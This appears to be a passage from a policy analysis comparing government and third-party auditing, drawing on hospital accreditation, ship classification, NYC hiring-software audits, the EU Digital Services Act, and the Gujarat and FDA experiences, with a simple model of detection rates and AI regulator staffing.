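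The dispute over these rates is more than 20 years old. *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the Joint Commission had failed to identify most of the hospitals where state teams found deficiencies. The Joint Commission replied that GAO's method was incomplete and did not assess the Commission's overall performance.

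Some of the objections to the disparity rate are sound. One missed deficiency counts against the accreditor even if it found all the others. In 2020 the Joint Commission had a disparity rate of 100 percent for psychiatric hospitals, but that was based on only five visits, and at each hospital it had found some of the same problems as the state team. The rate is also calculated as if the state team were always correct. If two state teams would often disagree about the same hospital, part of the gap is ordinary disagreement between inspectors, and the rate doesn't measure how much.

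Accreditors also argue that a hospital can change in the weeks between the two visits. That could explain a lapse in record-keeping, but it is a less plausible explanation for a defective fire barrier, which probably had the same defect two months earlier. Fire barriers and sprinklers were among the items that accreditors missed most often. In 2019 the Joint Commission missed serious deficiencies in the physical environment at 23 percent of the re-inspected hospitals, and other health and safety deficiencies at 31 percent.

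It is also unclear how much the missed deficiencies harmed patients. A study in the medical journal BMJ compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies reviewed, according to Becker's ASC Review's *The Joint Commission responds to study casting doubt on accreditation benefits*. The researchers concluded that the accredited hospitals did not seem to provide better care. The Joint Commission objected that the study compared "two radically different groups of hospitals", according to PSQH's *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?*. The study is evidence against the claim that accreditation improves care, but it doesn't show that patients were worse off with private inspectors than with state ones.

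CMS has decided to stop re-inspecting hospitals in this way. Under a rule it published in June 2026, which takes effect a year later, observers working for the government will accompany the accreditor's inspectors instead. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) scores the inspectors by the share of required conditions that the observers don't see them check. If the observers see them check 75 of 100, the "process disparity rate" is 25 percent. Most organizations that commented wanted CMS to phase out or abandon the re-inspections, because they burdened hospitals, required inspectors the agencies didn't have, and compared a hospital at two different times. In its comment on the draft rule, the National Center for Health Research supported using both methods.

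Observers on 30 trial visits in 2018 and 2019 found that some accreditors kept to a strict timetable even when a problem needed more investigation. Some relied on yes-or-no checklists, and some may have accepted a hospital's word without checking documents. These habits, which a second inspection can't reveal, could explain many missed deficiencies.

But the new score measures whether inspectors looked, not whether they found what was wrong. Inspectors may also work more carefully when someone is watching. CMS reports that accreditors did not seem to send their best teams to the trial visits, but an ordinary team could still make a special effort. Under the rule, observers will arrive unannounced, though CMS admits it may not always enforce this because the two teams have to coordinate their travel. The backchecks in Gujarat avoided this problem because the second team came separately.

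The rule also deals with conflicts of interest. According to CMS (2026), some accreditors warned facilities before an inspection or let them choose periods when they would not be inspected. Accreditors also sold consulting to facilities they accredited, often just before an inspection, according to a CMS (2026) fact sheet. The rule restricts such consulting and requires accreditors with poor scores to publish an improvement plan.

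An AI regulator shouldn't expect the auditors it approves to miss serious problems at the same rates, 42 percent of all companies and 88 percent of deficient ones. CMS could compare the accreditors' findings with detailed written conditions and the work of experienced state inspectors, and few AI regulators have either. Re-auditing would be easier for AI in one respect, though, because Corvane could keep an exact copy of the software that its laboratory tested. A second laboratory could examine the same version months later, so changes in the product couldn't explain a disagreement.

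### Ships and the Coast Guard

Classification societies are private organizations that write technical standards for ships and check whether ships meet them. Shipowners pay for this work. In 1995 the US Coast Guard began the Alternate Compliance Program, which lets the societies do many of the inspections that Coast Guard officers would otherwise do. Six societies had this authority during the investigation into the sinking of the cargo ship El Faro, according to The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Releases Final Report on El Faro Tragedy*.

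The Coast Guard kept its authority over the ships, and its officers were supposed to join some of the societies' inspections. MarineLink reports that these joint inspections became the exception over time, and that nobody held the societies accountable for substandard work.

El Faro entered the inspection program in 2006. On October 1, 2015, it lost engine power in Hurricane Joaquin on the way from Jacksonville to Puerto Rico and sank, killing all 33 people on board. The most important cause was the captain's decision to sail too close to the storm, according to News4JAX's *Coast Guard report calls El Faro disaster 'tragic and preventable'* (2017). The investigators considered the inspection program a contributing factor, although it did not directly cause the sinking.

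El Faro had sunk, so the investigators visited its sister ship, El Yunque, to learn about the layout and possible maintenance problems. *Steam Ship El Faro*, the U.S. Coast Guard's investigation report, explains that they found reasons for concern about inspections of both ships and several others. They widened the inquiry to the whole program, in which classification societies inspect ships on the government's behalf. The Coast Guard's traveling inspectors then checked other ships in the program and found that several had been sailing in substandard condition for long periods, although a society had been inspecting them.

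The investigators called for urgent and fundamental changes to how the Coast Guard ran the program. The Coast Guard's Commandant accepted much of the blame. In a memo quoted by the Penobscot Bay Pilot, the Commandant wrote that the agency had failed to oversee the society adequately in this case and had not kept up the skills and policies needed for such oversight in general. The Commandant also wrote that outside inspection had gone from "an option to a necessity" for both the Coast Guard and the industry. The Coast Guard knew its oversight had failed, but by then ending the program would have been very difficult.

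The organizations involved faced few consequences. Konrad (2017), in *El Faro MBI Report*, notes that the Marine Board of Investigation described serious failures by the ship's managers, Coast Guard personnel and the American Bureau of Shipping, the classification society. The board's only enforcement recommendation was to seek civil penalties against the company that managed the ship.

The ship case has no equivalent of the hospitals' disparity rate. The traveling inspectors found bad ships, but they searched for them after a disaster and did not draw a random sample, so we can't tell from their findings what share of the program's ships were unsafe. The investigators recommended an annual report on how often inspectors forbid ships to sail, broken down by ship type, according to Professional Mariner's *Key recommendations*. They also recommended a national center of expertise to oversee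 all the outside organizations that work for the Coast Guard.

This experience carries over only partly to AI, because a surveyor can see a corroded vent or a worn seal, while no equally simple check exists for a chatbot's hidden abilities. The case is more useful as evidence of how oversight can decline unnoticed. El Faro sailed under the program for nine years before it sank, and an absence of accidents in those years would have been weak evidence of the quality of the inspections. The Commandant wanted the lessons applied to every Coast Guard program that relies similarly on third parties (U.S. Coast Guard memo).

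### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer that uses this software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The city started enforcing the law in July 2023.

The auditor's main calculation is an "impact ratio," which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio is 30 percent divided by 50 percent, or 0.6. Under a rule of thumb in federal employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 can be a sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and go on using the tool. The law relies on publicity and on other laws against discrimination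 to deter this.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law by checking that employers have posted their audits and notices and by handling complaints, but it doesn't run its own bias tests. Its task is much smaller than inspecting a hospital, but the evidence suggests that the department did it badly and that employers complied poorly.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or about 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13. The law applies only if a tool largely replaces or substantially assists human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A missing report could therefore mean that the employer uses no such tool, has interpreted the law narrowly, or is ignoring it. An outsider can't tell which, a situation the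 paper calls "null compliance".

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews. The Comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the department had found a problem in only one case among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Nobody had yet ruled on the 17 potential violations.

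The department had particular difficulty when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This is a serious weakness, because those employers are the most likely to be breaking the law. Complaints from applicants can't easily make up for it, since many don't know that software has screened them.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

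New York's is the only one of the four cases that consists entirely of audits of automated decision tools, but it provides little evidence about the quality of the auditors' work. Neither Wright and colleagues nor the Comptroller's comparison of the 32 companies tested the auditors' calculations. The problem arose before any audit took place, because the city did not know which employers needed one. Illinois should find this easier, since its audit law applies to a few very large developers and a missing audit would be obvious. A law that covered every business using an AI product would have the same problem as New York's, unless it also required those businesses to register the product.

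### Large online platforms in the EU

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing the risks its service creates. The auditor then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion is anything other than positive, the company has a month to say how it will respond, but it can keep operating.

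The European Commission delegated the yearly check but kept its own powers to demand information, inspect companies and fine them. A company may remove confidential information from the audit report it publishes, but it must send the full report to its national regulator and the Commission. Illinois doesn't require AI developers to send authorities the full report.

Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, cite a concern about "audit capture", in which platforms could use their market power to influence auditors. They also want researchers, journalists and civil society groups to examine platforms, because these groups have no contract with the company. The DSA already gives some researchers a right to access platform data.

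**The Commission's first fine under the DSA** shows what its own investigations can add. On December 5, 2025, it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches. X's paid blue checkmark misled users, its advertising database was unreliable and incomplete, and the company obstructed researchers' access to public data (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Anyone could pay for the checkmark, which was supposed to mark an account as "verified" (European Commission, 2025, *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*).

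The timing suggests that the Commission did not need an auditor to identify what to investigate at X. It placed X under the strictest rules in April 2023 and investigated for about two years before the decision, according to Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025), so the inquiry began around the end of 2023. The strictest duties apply four months after a platform's designation, so X's first year of duties, which the first audit had to cover, did not end until the summer of 2024.

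X's auditors may have reported these breaches and X may have left them in place, so the fine does not prove that the auditors missed or concealed them. Finding out would require comparing the auditor's opinion on each of the three duties with the Commission's finding for the same period. If both found a breach, the audit detected the problem but did not change X's behavior. If the auditor found X compliant with a duty it was breaching, the auditor either missed the breach or concealed it. If the auditor gave no opinion on that duty, the audit had a gap in its scope. Each result would call for a different remedy, and only a mistaken or dishonest finding of compliance would be evidence that company-paid auditors are unreliable.

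Even a full comparison would be less informative than the hospital data, because CMS chose its hospitals to represent each accreditor's work, while the Commission investigates platforms it already suspects. Auditors could look worse in the Commission's cases than they usually are.

The case also shows that direct investigation can be slow. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that more than two and a half years passed between X's designation and the fine, and that X then had 90 working days to fix the advertising database and researchers' access. A frontier AI developer could release several new models in two and a half years. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reports that the fine was also lower than expected. An audit opinion, however, could not have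 forced X to do anything.

Of the four cases, the DSA most closely resembles the proposed federal AI schemes, because it covers a few very large technology companies and combines annual audits with the regulator's own work. But the X decision concerned fairly visible conduct. An ordinary user can see a checkmark, and a researcher knows when a company has refused access to data. The Commission would find it much harder to prove that a model had a hidden dangerous ability.

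### Where the cases agree and where they conflict

| Case | What the government still checked | Who took a second look | What they found | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Complaints, and about 3% of accredited hospitals | State inspectors | Accreditors had missed serious deficiencies at 42% of re-inspected hospitals | State inspectors can be wrong too |
| Ships | Joint inspections, which became rare | Coast Guard traveling inspectors | Several ships in long-term substandard condition | They did not choose ships at random |
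| Hiring software | Whether employers had posted audits and notices | The State Comptroller | 17 potential violations, where the city had found one | Nobody tested the bias audits themselves |
| Online platforms | Compliance with the DSA, through its own investigations | The European Commission | Three breaches by X | The auditors may have reported the same breaches |

In each case, the clearest evidence of a problem came from people whom the audited company neither chose nor paid. These people found problems that routine oversight had missed or tolerated, except so far in the EU, where the system is much newer than the hospital and ship programs. The checks that found these problems were limited or short-lived. State teams re-inspected only a small share of hospitals and then stopped, and the Coast Guard sent its traveling inspectors only after a disaster.

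The evidence from these cases is mixed on whether government inspectors are better than private ones. The hospital figures are based on the assumption that they are. In New York, however, the department's own staff missed most of the potential violations when they reviewed companies, even though they mainly had to check whether documents existed. Government examiners are more independent of the company, but they can still be careless or poorly trained.

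The weaknesses also differed across the three cases. Hospitals were inspected, but the inspectors missed problems. In New York, many of the required audits may never have taken place. In the EU, an accurate audit could have had no effect without the Commission's power to fine. Better auditors would help most with the hospitals' problem, but would do little about an employer that never hires an auditor or a platform that ignores a negative report.

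The sharpest conflict is over how a government should check its auditors. Medicare is replacing separate re-inspections with joint visits, partly because two full inspections within 60 days are a burden. The Coast Guard also relied on joint visits, and they gradually stopped happening. The same could happen to Medicare's, because during its trials accreditors often changed or canceled inspections a day or two beforehand, and the observers had to rearrange their travel, sometimes at the government's expense.

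## How should scarce regulator capacity be weighed against weaker oversight?

A regulator with few inspectors can examine a small number of systems well or let outside auditors examine all of them less reliably. A simple model shows roughly when each choice catches more defects. Its numbers are illustrative because no AI scheme has yet produced the data to replace them.

Suppose *N* systems are on the market and the regulator can audit *K* of them a year, chosen at random. When it audits a system with a serious defect, it finds the defect with probability *r*. Direct audit therefore catches a share (*K*/*N*) × *r* of all serious defects.

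Approved auditors examine every system. They find a serious defect with probability *a* and report it, once found, with probability *h*, so the regulator learns of a share *a* × *h* of serious defects. The two probabilities are separate in the model because better tests raise *a*, while independence and supervision mostly raise *h*.

A regulator that also re-audits a random share *b* of the systems can catch some of what the auditors missed or hid. Together, the auditors and the regulator catch *ah* + (1 − *ah*) × *b* × *r*.

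### Two hundred systems and twenty audits

If 40 of 200 face-recognition products like Corvane's have a serious defect and the regulator can audit only 20 products a year, it will audit four defective ones on average. Excellent inspectors, who detect 90 percent of the defective products they audit (*r* = 0.9), would catch 3.6 of those four, or 9 percent of the 40.

If the regulator leaves the work to laboratories that are less skilled (*a* = 0.6) and report only 40 percent of what they find, the laboratories will find 24 of the 40 defective products, report 9.6 and withhold the other 14.4. The regulator then learns of 24 percent of the defective products, which is bad but still much better than the result from excellent inspectors who rarely visit.

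The regulator could also split its budget, spending half on supervising the laboratories, which raises *h* to 0.8, and half on re-auditing ten products. The laboratories would then report 19.2 of the 40 defective products and the re-audits would catch about one more, for a total of about 50 percent.

| Who audits | 200 systems | 5 developers, expert regulator | 5 developers, inexpert regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
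| Regulator only | 9% | 90% | 30% |
| Outside auditors only, poorly supervised (*h* = 0.4) | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Outside auditors only, well supervised (*h* = 0.8) | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Both, with good supervision | 50% | 95% | 64% |

Nearly all of the improvement from 24 to 50 percent comes from the change in *h*. If the regulator spent its whole budget on 20 re-audits and the laboratories stayed as reticent as before, the total would be only 31 percent. Moving half the money into supervision is worthwhile if it raises *h* from 0.4 to at least about 0.46. The first Gujarat experiment, in which new rules for auditors removed about 80 percent of the exaggeration, suggests much larger gains are possible where a second team can repeat the measurement.

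Delegation catches as many defects as direct audit when *ah* equals (*K*/*N*) × *r*. In this example that happens at *h* = 0.15, so the laboratories could hide 85 percent of what they found and still match the regulator. The required *h* rises with the share of products the regulator can audit itself. If it could audit 80 of the 200 products, the laboratories would have to report 60 percent of their findings. If it could audit more than two-thirds of the products, even laboratories that reported everything would catch fewer defects than the regulator, because they find only 60 percent of defects.

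An *h* of 0.4 may be too high. Before the Gujarat reform, auditors reported about one plant over the smoke limit for every eight that exceeded it, which corresponds to an *ah* of roughly 0.12. At that level, delegation beats an excellent regulator only if the regulator can cover less than about 13 percent of the market.

The comparison also makes delegation look better than it is, because it holds the regulator's budget fixed and ignores what companies pay. If each laboratory audit costs $100,000, companies spend $20 million a year to have all 200 products audited. A regulator that collected the same amount in fees, and could audit at the same price, could examine every product itself and catch 90 percent. Delegation is then attractive only if something other than money limits the regulator, such as slow hiring or salaries too low to attract specialists. Regulators do face such limits, but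 a legislature can change them.

### Five developers

When only five developers matter, a regulator may be able to audit all of them. With *r* = 0.9, it catches 90 percent of serious defects on its own, and replacing its audits with those of well-supervised outside auditors would cut that to 48 percent. Using both catches about 95 percent. The extra five points may be worth it if the defects are dangerous enough, but the regulator has to pay for supervision on top of its own audits.

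The result changes if the regulator's staff don't know how to test frontier models. With *r* = 0.3, direct audit catches 30 percent, well-supervised outside auditors catch 48 percent, and the two together catch 64 percent. This lack of expertise is the strongest argument for using outside auditors when there are few companies to examine.

However, this depends on a regulator with weak technical staff being good at supervision, and people who can find only 30 percent of defects themselves will often fail to recognize a bad audit. If *h* stays at 0.4, outside auditors catch 24 percent of defects, less than the 30 percent the regulator catches alone, and the two together catch 47 percent. A regulator can't make up for missing expertise just by delegating, but it can use outside auditors while it builds that expertise.

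Stein and colleagues also favor more public auditing when risks are high and there are few developers, and private support when there are many audits to do. They did not measure how many defects either arrangement catches.

### What if the regulator chooses where to look?

A sensible regulator chooses companies to check partly by following up complaints, returning to past offenders and giving some products more attention than others. A second experiment in Gujarat, run alongside the one on auditors, measured the value of choosing companies this way.

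*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a pollution regulator roughly doubled its inspections at 480 randomly chosen plants and treated another 480 as usual. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random, and the officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a plant was in.

Doubling the inspections did little to improve compliance with pollution limits. In plants with neither extra inspections nor reformed audits, 61 percent of pollution readings were within the legal limit. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that extra inspections raised this share by 3.7 percentage points, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. A letter reminding plants of their legal obligations had no clear effect.

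The regulator already knew where many of the worst polluters were. When it chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published by Microeconomic Insights, reports that the random inspections found many more plants slightly over the limit, but no more plants at five or ten times the limit. Since the regulator seldom punished any but extreme polluters, an average plant had little to fear from another visit.

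Using a statistical model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator targets reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. If an AI regulator chose its targets equally well, its 20 audits would include 12 defective products instead of four, and it would catch 10.8 of the 40 defective products, or 27 percent. Direct audit would then catch slightly more than the poorly supervised laboratories, which catch 24 percent, and the break-even value of *h* would rise from 0.15 to 0.45. Good supervision plus ten targeted re-audits would still catch the most, at 55 percent.

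The factor of three is only a rough guide because it measures reductions in pollution, not defects found. It also comes from a regulator with years of experience of its plants. When the researchers took their own pollution readings and kept them from the regulator, plants at more than five times the limit still received about 0.7 more inspections over the next year than plants within it, compared with an average of 1.4 inspections. Inspectors evidently knew things that weren't in their files, and a new AI regulator would start with almost none of this knowledge.

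Even the Gujarat regulator had poor information, because it had to judge a year's pollution from a couple of spot checks of about half an hour each. Microeconomic Insights mentions stronger environmental audits as one way to improve that information. Outside auditors could also help an AI regulator by examining everything and giving it a reason to look harder at certain companies. But a lenient auditor's report could lead inspectors to skip the company they should visit.

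Because the two Gujarat experiments overlapped, 117 plants had both reformed audits and extra inspections. The supplement by Duflo and colleagues allows a comparison with plants that had neither. Compliance was 2.9 percentage points higher with reformed audits alone, 3.7 points higher with extra inspections alone, and 2.9 points higher with both. These estimates are imprecise, and the data are compatible with a combined effect anywhere from about 11 points below to 3 points above the sum of the two separate effects.

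The result doesn't contradict the model, which counts the defects the regulator learns about and doesn't measure whether companies fix them. But it is a reason to be careful with the 95 percent and 64 percent figures. A second source of information may improve safety less than it improves the regulator's knowledge, particularly if the regulator doesn't act on most of what it learns.

### Did re-review use up the savings in US medical devices?

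Re-audits keep auditors honest, but they use the staff time that delegation was supposed to free. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had this problem with medical devices.

Makers of many low-to-moderate-risk medical devices need 510(k) clearance, which requires them to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under a program that dates from a 1997 law, the maker of an eligible device can go first to an accredited outside organization, which reviews the application and sends the FDA a recommendation. The FDA is then supposed to decide within 30 days. The agency hoped the program would free its own reviewers for riskier devices.

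In a plan to reform the program, the FDA acknowledged that it had routinely re-reviewed applications for many types of device, and that this had kept the program from fulfilling its purpose. Complex devices were more likely to need re-review, but until 2017 the law did not let the agency tailor the list of eligible types. Outside reviewers also lacked resources that FDA staff had, such as confidential files on earlier devices and experienced colleagues to ask. The FDA aimed for at least 85 percent of these applications to need no substantive re-review by the end of fiscal year 2021.

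Re-review can cancel the savings from outside review. Suppose reading an outside review takes 20 percent of the effort of doing the review from scratch, and the agency fully repeats a share *b* of the outside reviews. Compared with doing every review itself, the agency saves 80 percent minus *b* of the effort. At the FDA's goal of 15 percent re-review, it would save 65 percent. At 80 percent re-review it would save nothing, and above that the program would take more staff time than it freed.

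The FDA's remedy was to make re-review depend on the outside reviewer's record. It planned to re-review everything from a new reviewer until enough of the recommendations matched its own. After that it would check only occasional applications, less often as the reviewer kept doing well, and it could go back to checking everything if one review fell short. An AI regulator could copy this approach, which focuses effort on the auditors the regulator knows least. It should keep the timing of later checks unpredictable so that trusted auditors can't tell when their work will go unchecked.

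It isn't clear whether the FDA met its goal, because its *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report*, which covers October 2022 to March 2026, does not give a re-review rate. The report does show that the agency does not automatically accept outside reviewers' recommendations. Reviewers recommended clearance in all 233 cases that had closed. The FDA cleared 203 and refused nine, and the other 21 were withdrawn, deleted or otherwise closed. The agency asked for more information 64 times.

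The recommendations may be unanimous because outside reviewers let companies fix problems before forwarding an application to the FDA, and a company that can't fix them may never get that far. The nine refusals are stronger evidence of lax review. In each, the FDA rejected a device that an accredited reviewer had recommended, and together they make up about 4 percent of the cases in which the agency ruled on the device.

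By then, low use of the program probably limited savings more than re-review did. Two members of Congress wrote in a letter that the program's share of applications fell from a peak of 9.3 percent in 2008 to 2.4 percent in 2020 (Office of Rep. Crenshaw, 2024). Even if each outside review had saved the FDA all the work on an average application, the program would have freed only about 2.4 percent of the effort spent on 510(k) reviews in 2020. The agency accepted 77 outside reviews in fiscal year 2023, 68 in 2024 and 67 in 2025. Only two of the nine listed organizations completed at least five in any of those years. BioWorld's *Third party reviews of 510k applications trending nearly flat since 2018* also describes a modest effect on the agency's workload.

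Companies had little reason to use outside reviewers. Applications decided in fiscal year 2025 spent an average of 74 days with the outside organization before reaching the FDA, and the whole process averaged 141 days. If the FDA might repeat the review anyway, applying to it directly would often look simpler to a company. Re-review can reduce savings both by taking up agency staff time and by discouraging companies from using outside reviewers.

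That second effect would matter in a voluntary AI scheme, but not where the law requires every company to hire an auditor. The FDA and the device industry have not given up on the American program. According to minutes from early 2026, they agreed to include it in their next user-fee agreement.

### When the outside auditors become the bottleneck

The certification model assumes there are enough auditors to examine every system. Europe's experience with medical devices shows what can happen when there are too few.

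After the scandal over PIP's breast implants, which were filled with industrial silicone, the EU replaced its medical device rules with a stricter regulation that took full effect in May 2021. Notified bodies had to qualify for designation again under tougher requirements. They then had to assess both new devices and older ones whose certificates were due to expire by May 2024.

The notified bodies could not keep up with the demand for certification. In March 2023, 14 months before the deadline, the EU passed Regulation (EU) 2023/607, which gave many older medical devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, to meet the new rules. Its preamble cites the notified bodies' insufficient capacity, the risk of device shortages, and many manufacturers' lack of readiness. The extension covered only devices that still met the old rules and posed no unacceptable risk, and whose makers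 applied to a notified body by May 2024.

The EU had tightened the rules partly to get better audits, which in the model means raising *a* and *h*. But stricter requirements for auditors can also reduce the number of systems they audit. If well-supervised laboratories could examine only half of the 200 face-recognition products, and the rest stayed on sale without an audit, the share of defects caught would fall from 50 to about 27 percent. Keeping unaudited products off the market would avoid this, but in the EU's case patients would have lost devices they needed, so lawmakers chose to wait.

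A regulator that delegates audits to shorten its own queue may only move the queue to the auditors. This could happen under the AI Act, for which member states have been slow to designate notified bodies. Medical devices had the advantage of an established auditing industry, which most AI products lack.

### Blind spots, deterrence and disasters

The combined figures assume that the regulator is as likely to find a defect the auditors missed as any other defect. This is optimistic if both use the same tests, because a second examination adds much more when it uses different methods. If an expert regulator auditing five developers can find everything the outside auditors can find and more, the auditors tell it nothing new, and using both catches 90 percent of defects instead of 95. If an inexpert regulator finds only defects that the auditors also find, the total falls from 64 to 54 percent.

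The model also leaves out deterrence, which does not rise smoothly with the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company can fix a defect for $1 million or risk a $3 million fine. The expected fine is $270,000 at a 9 percent chance of detection and $720,000 at 24 percent, so in both cases a company that cares only about money leaves the defect in place. At 50 percent the expected fine is $1.5 million, and the company fixes it. A regulator that moves from 9 to 24 percent might see no change in behavior and wrongly conclude that better detection doesn't work. Higher fines could also lead the company to fix the defect without more audits, provided it believed it would have to pay.

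Counting every defect equally is a more serious flaw. Suppose ten of the 200 products could cause a disaster and the regulator can tell which ones. If it used its ten re-audits on those, it would catch about 95 percent of their serious defects instead of 50 percent. The share caught across all 200 products would stay at about 50 percent, because the number of re-audits would be the same.

However, laboratories examining the other 190 products would learn that nobody would repeat their work, so *h* might fall for those products. If it dropped back to 0.4, the total would fall to about 28 percent. A regulator in this position needs to keep a few re-audits for ordinary products, even though each one is unlikely to find much.

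The regulator may also relax because certificates exist. This happened to the US Coast Guard, whose joint inspections with classification societies gradually became rare. Suppose the regulator with 200 products cuts its re-audits from ten to five and stops supervising the laboratories, so that *h* returns to 0.4. The share of defects caught would fall from 50 to about 26 percent, and the loss would be larger with few developers. Every product would still have a certificate, so a legislature looking for savings might not notice the drop.

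### How much capacity do AI regulators need?

A regulator's staff, as well as its market, determines whether it resembles the one with 200 products or the one with five developers. In the published version of their study, Stein and colleagues make a first, rough estimate that direct auditing of advanced AI would take hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU. They base this on staffing in comparable industries, scaled to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. The industry has since grown a great deal, but the number of leading developers, which probably matters more for auditing, has not grown in proportion.

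They also expect some tests to need up to a dozen auditors for a single threat, such as help with biological weapons. Suppose there are five developers and four threats, and a team of 12 needs three months to test one model for one threat. Testing one model from each developer every year would take 20 tests. Each team could do four a year, so the regulator would need five teams, or 60 people. If each developer released three major models a year, it would need 180. It would also need managers, lawyers and security staff.

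Most of these people would have to be specialists. More than 70 percent of staff in the FDA's auditing teams are technical experts, according to Stein and colleagues. An agency that only oversees private auditors can employ more generalists. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies whom they can appoint quickly when demand surges.

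Current plans are smaller or uncertain. The European Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time staff for the AI Office's wider duties. That is not quite enough to fill five such teams, and those staff would have other work as well. In the United States, the June 2026 House draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, which could also collect fees from licensed auditors and large developers, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. But the draft is not law, and even if it passed, Congress would still have to decide whether to provide the $100 million.

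If each specialist cost $400,000 a year, including computing and overhead, $100 million would pay for 250 people. On these assumptions, that would be enough to test the five developers' major models directly. CAISI would also have to write standards, track AI progress, support tools for detecting synthetic content and run the licensing scheme, so fewer than 250 could work on audits. If Congress later extended mandatory audits from a few developers to thousands of AI products, $100 million would not be enough.

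## When should third-party audit add to direct audit, and when can it replace it?

A legislature that can pay for more inspectors still has to decide which systems those inspectors should examine themselves. The main disagreement is over whether a third-party audit can ever replace the regulator's own. It replaces the regulator's audit if the regulator would otherwise have examined the product and now doesn't. The regulator may still re-audit a small random sample to check on the auditors, but its staff never examine most of the products.

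### Adding outside audits without replacing anything

The most cautious position is that private auditing should supplement government regulation and never replace it. An auditor can't fine a company or order a recall, and it usually depends on the company's fees. The American hospital and ship programs support this position, because in both, government inspectors found serious problems that private inspectors had missed or tolerated.

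But a government can set limits, punish violations and supervise auditors without testing products itself. Few people in the AI debate want the government to give up regulation, so the cautious position does little to settle whether third-party audit can replace direct audit unless it also requires the regulator's staff to keep auditing.

That stricter version, which bans replacement, is practical mainly where there are few systems to examine. A regulator that can audit only a tenth of the products each year has to rely on outside audits for the rest or leave some products waiting ten years for an inspector.

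The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, holds that outside assessments can complement developers' internal safety processes but can't replace them. This is reasonable, since a developer has to test a model while building it, but it leaves open whether the government should test too. Developers also have an interest in keeping outside assessment secondary to work they control.

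### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, would delegate much more than the audit. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to turn a goal such as fairness into a test. When governments leave that task to industry standards bodies, private engineers make political choices. The standards may also leave the technical question open. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, has companies set objectives such as fairness but lets each one work out the technical details.

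Under the proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Each company must hire one of them and may switch to another. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalizes violations. In Stein and colleagues' terms, it develops the audit, collects the evidence and judges that evidence. The government judges the private regulator by its results.

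For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. A private regulator could collect data from its clients' cars and use machine learning to detect risky driving before it causes a crash. If its clients still exceeded the maximum rate, the government could suspend its license. Hadfield and Clark expect that a government could supervise perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. The government would still run its own checks, such as auditing random samples of a bank's transactions for money laundering.

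Clark works for Anthropic, which would have to buy these services. An earlier version of the idea, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), appeared before ChatGPT. A letter from the philanthropic organization Omidyar Network, quoted in the California Assembly committee's analysis, described SB 813 in similar terms, with the state choosing outcomes and accredited experts verifying them. The enacted law doesn't go that far.

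One objection is that private regulators would compete by being lenient, because companies would prefer the regulator that is cheapest to obey. New York's vehicle inspection garages became more lenient as competition increased, even though the state licensed them and fixed their prices.

Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because any that missed the government's targets would lose its license. Rivals would also have a reason to expose cheating. This is a good answer where the government can measure the outcome. Suppose two private regulators each oversee cars that drive 100 million miles a year in similar conditions, and one group has 100 injury crashes while the other has 150. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 years, so the government would have good grounds to act.

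The reply is much weaker for rare disasters. Suppose five AI developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe under a lenient regulator, and a 0.1 percent chance under a strict one. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 61 percent under the lenient regulator (0.99⁵⁰) and 95 percent under the strict one (0.999⁵⁰). Ten years without a catastrophe is the most likely result in both cases, so it would give the government little evidence about which kind of regulator it had licensed.

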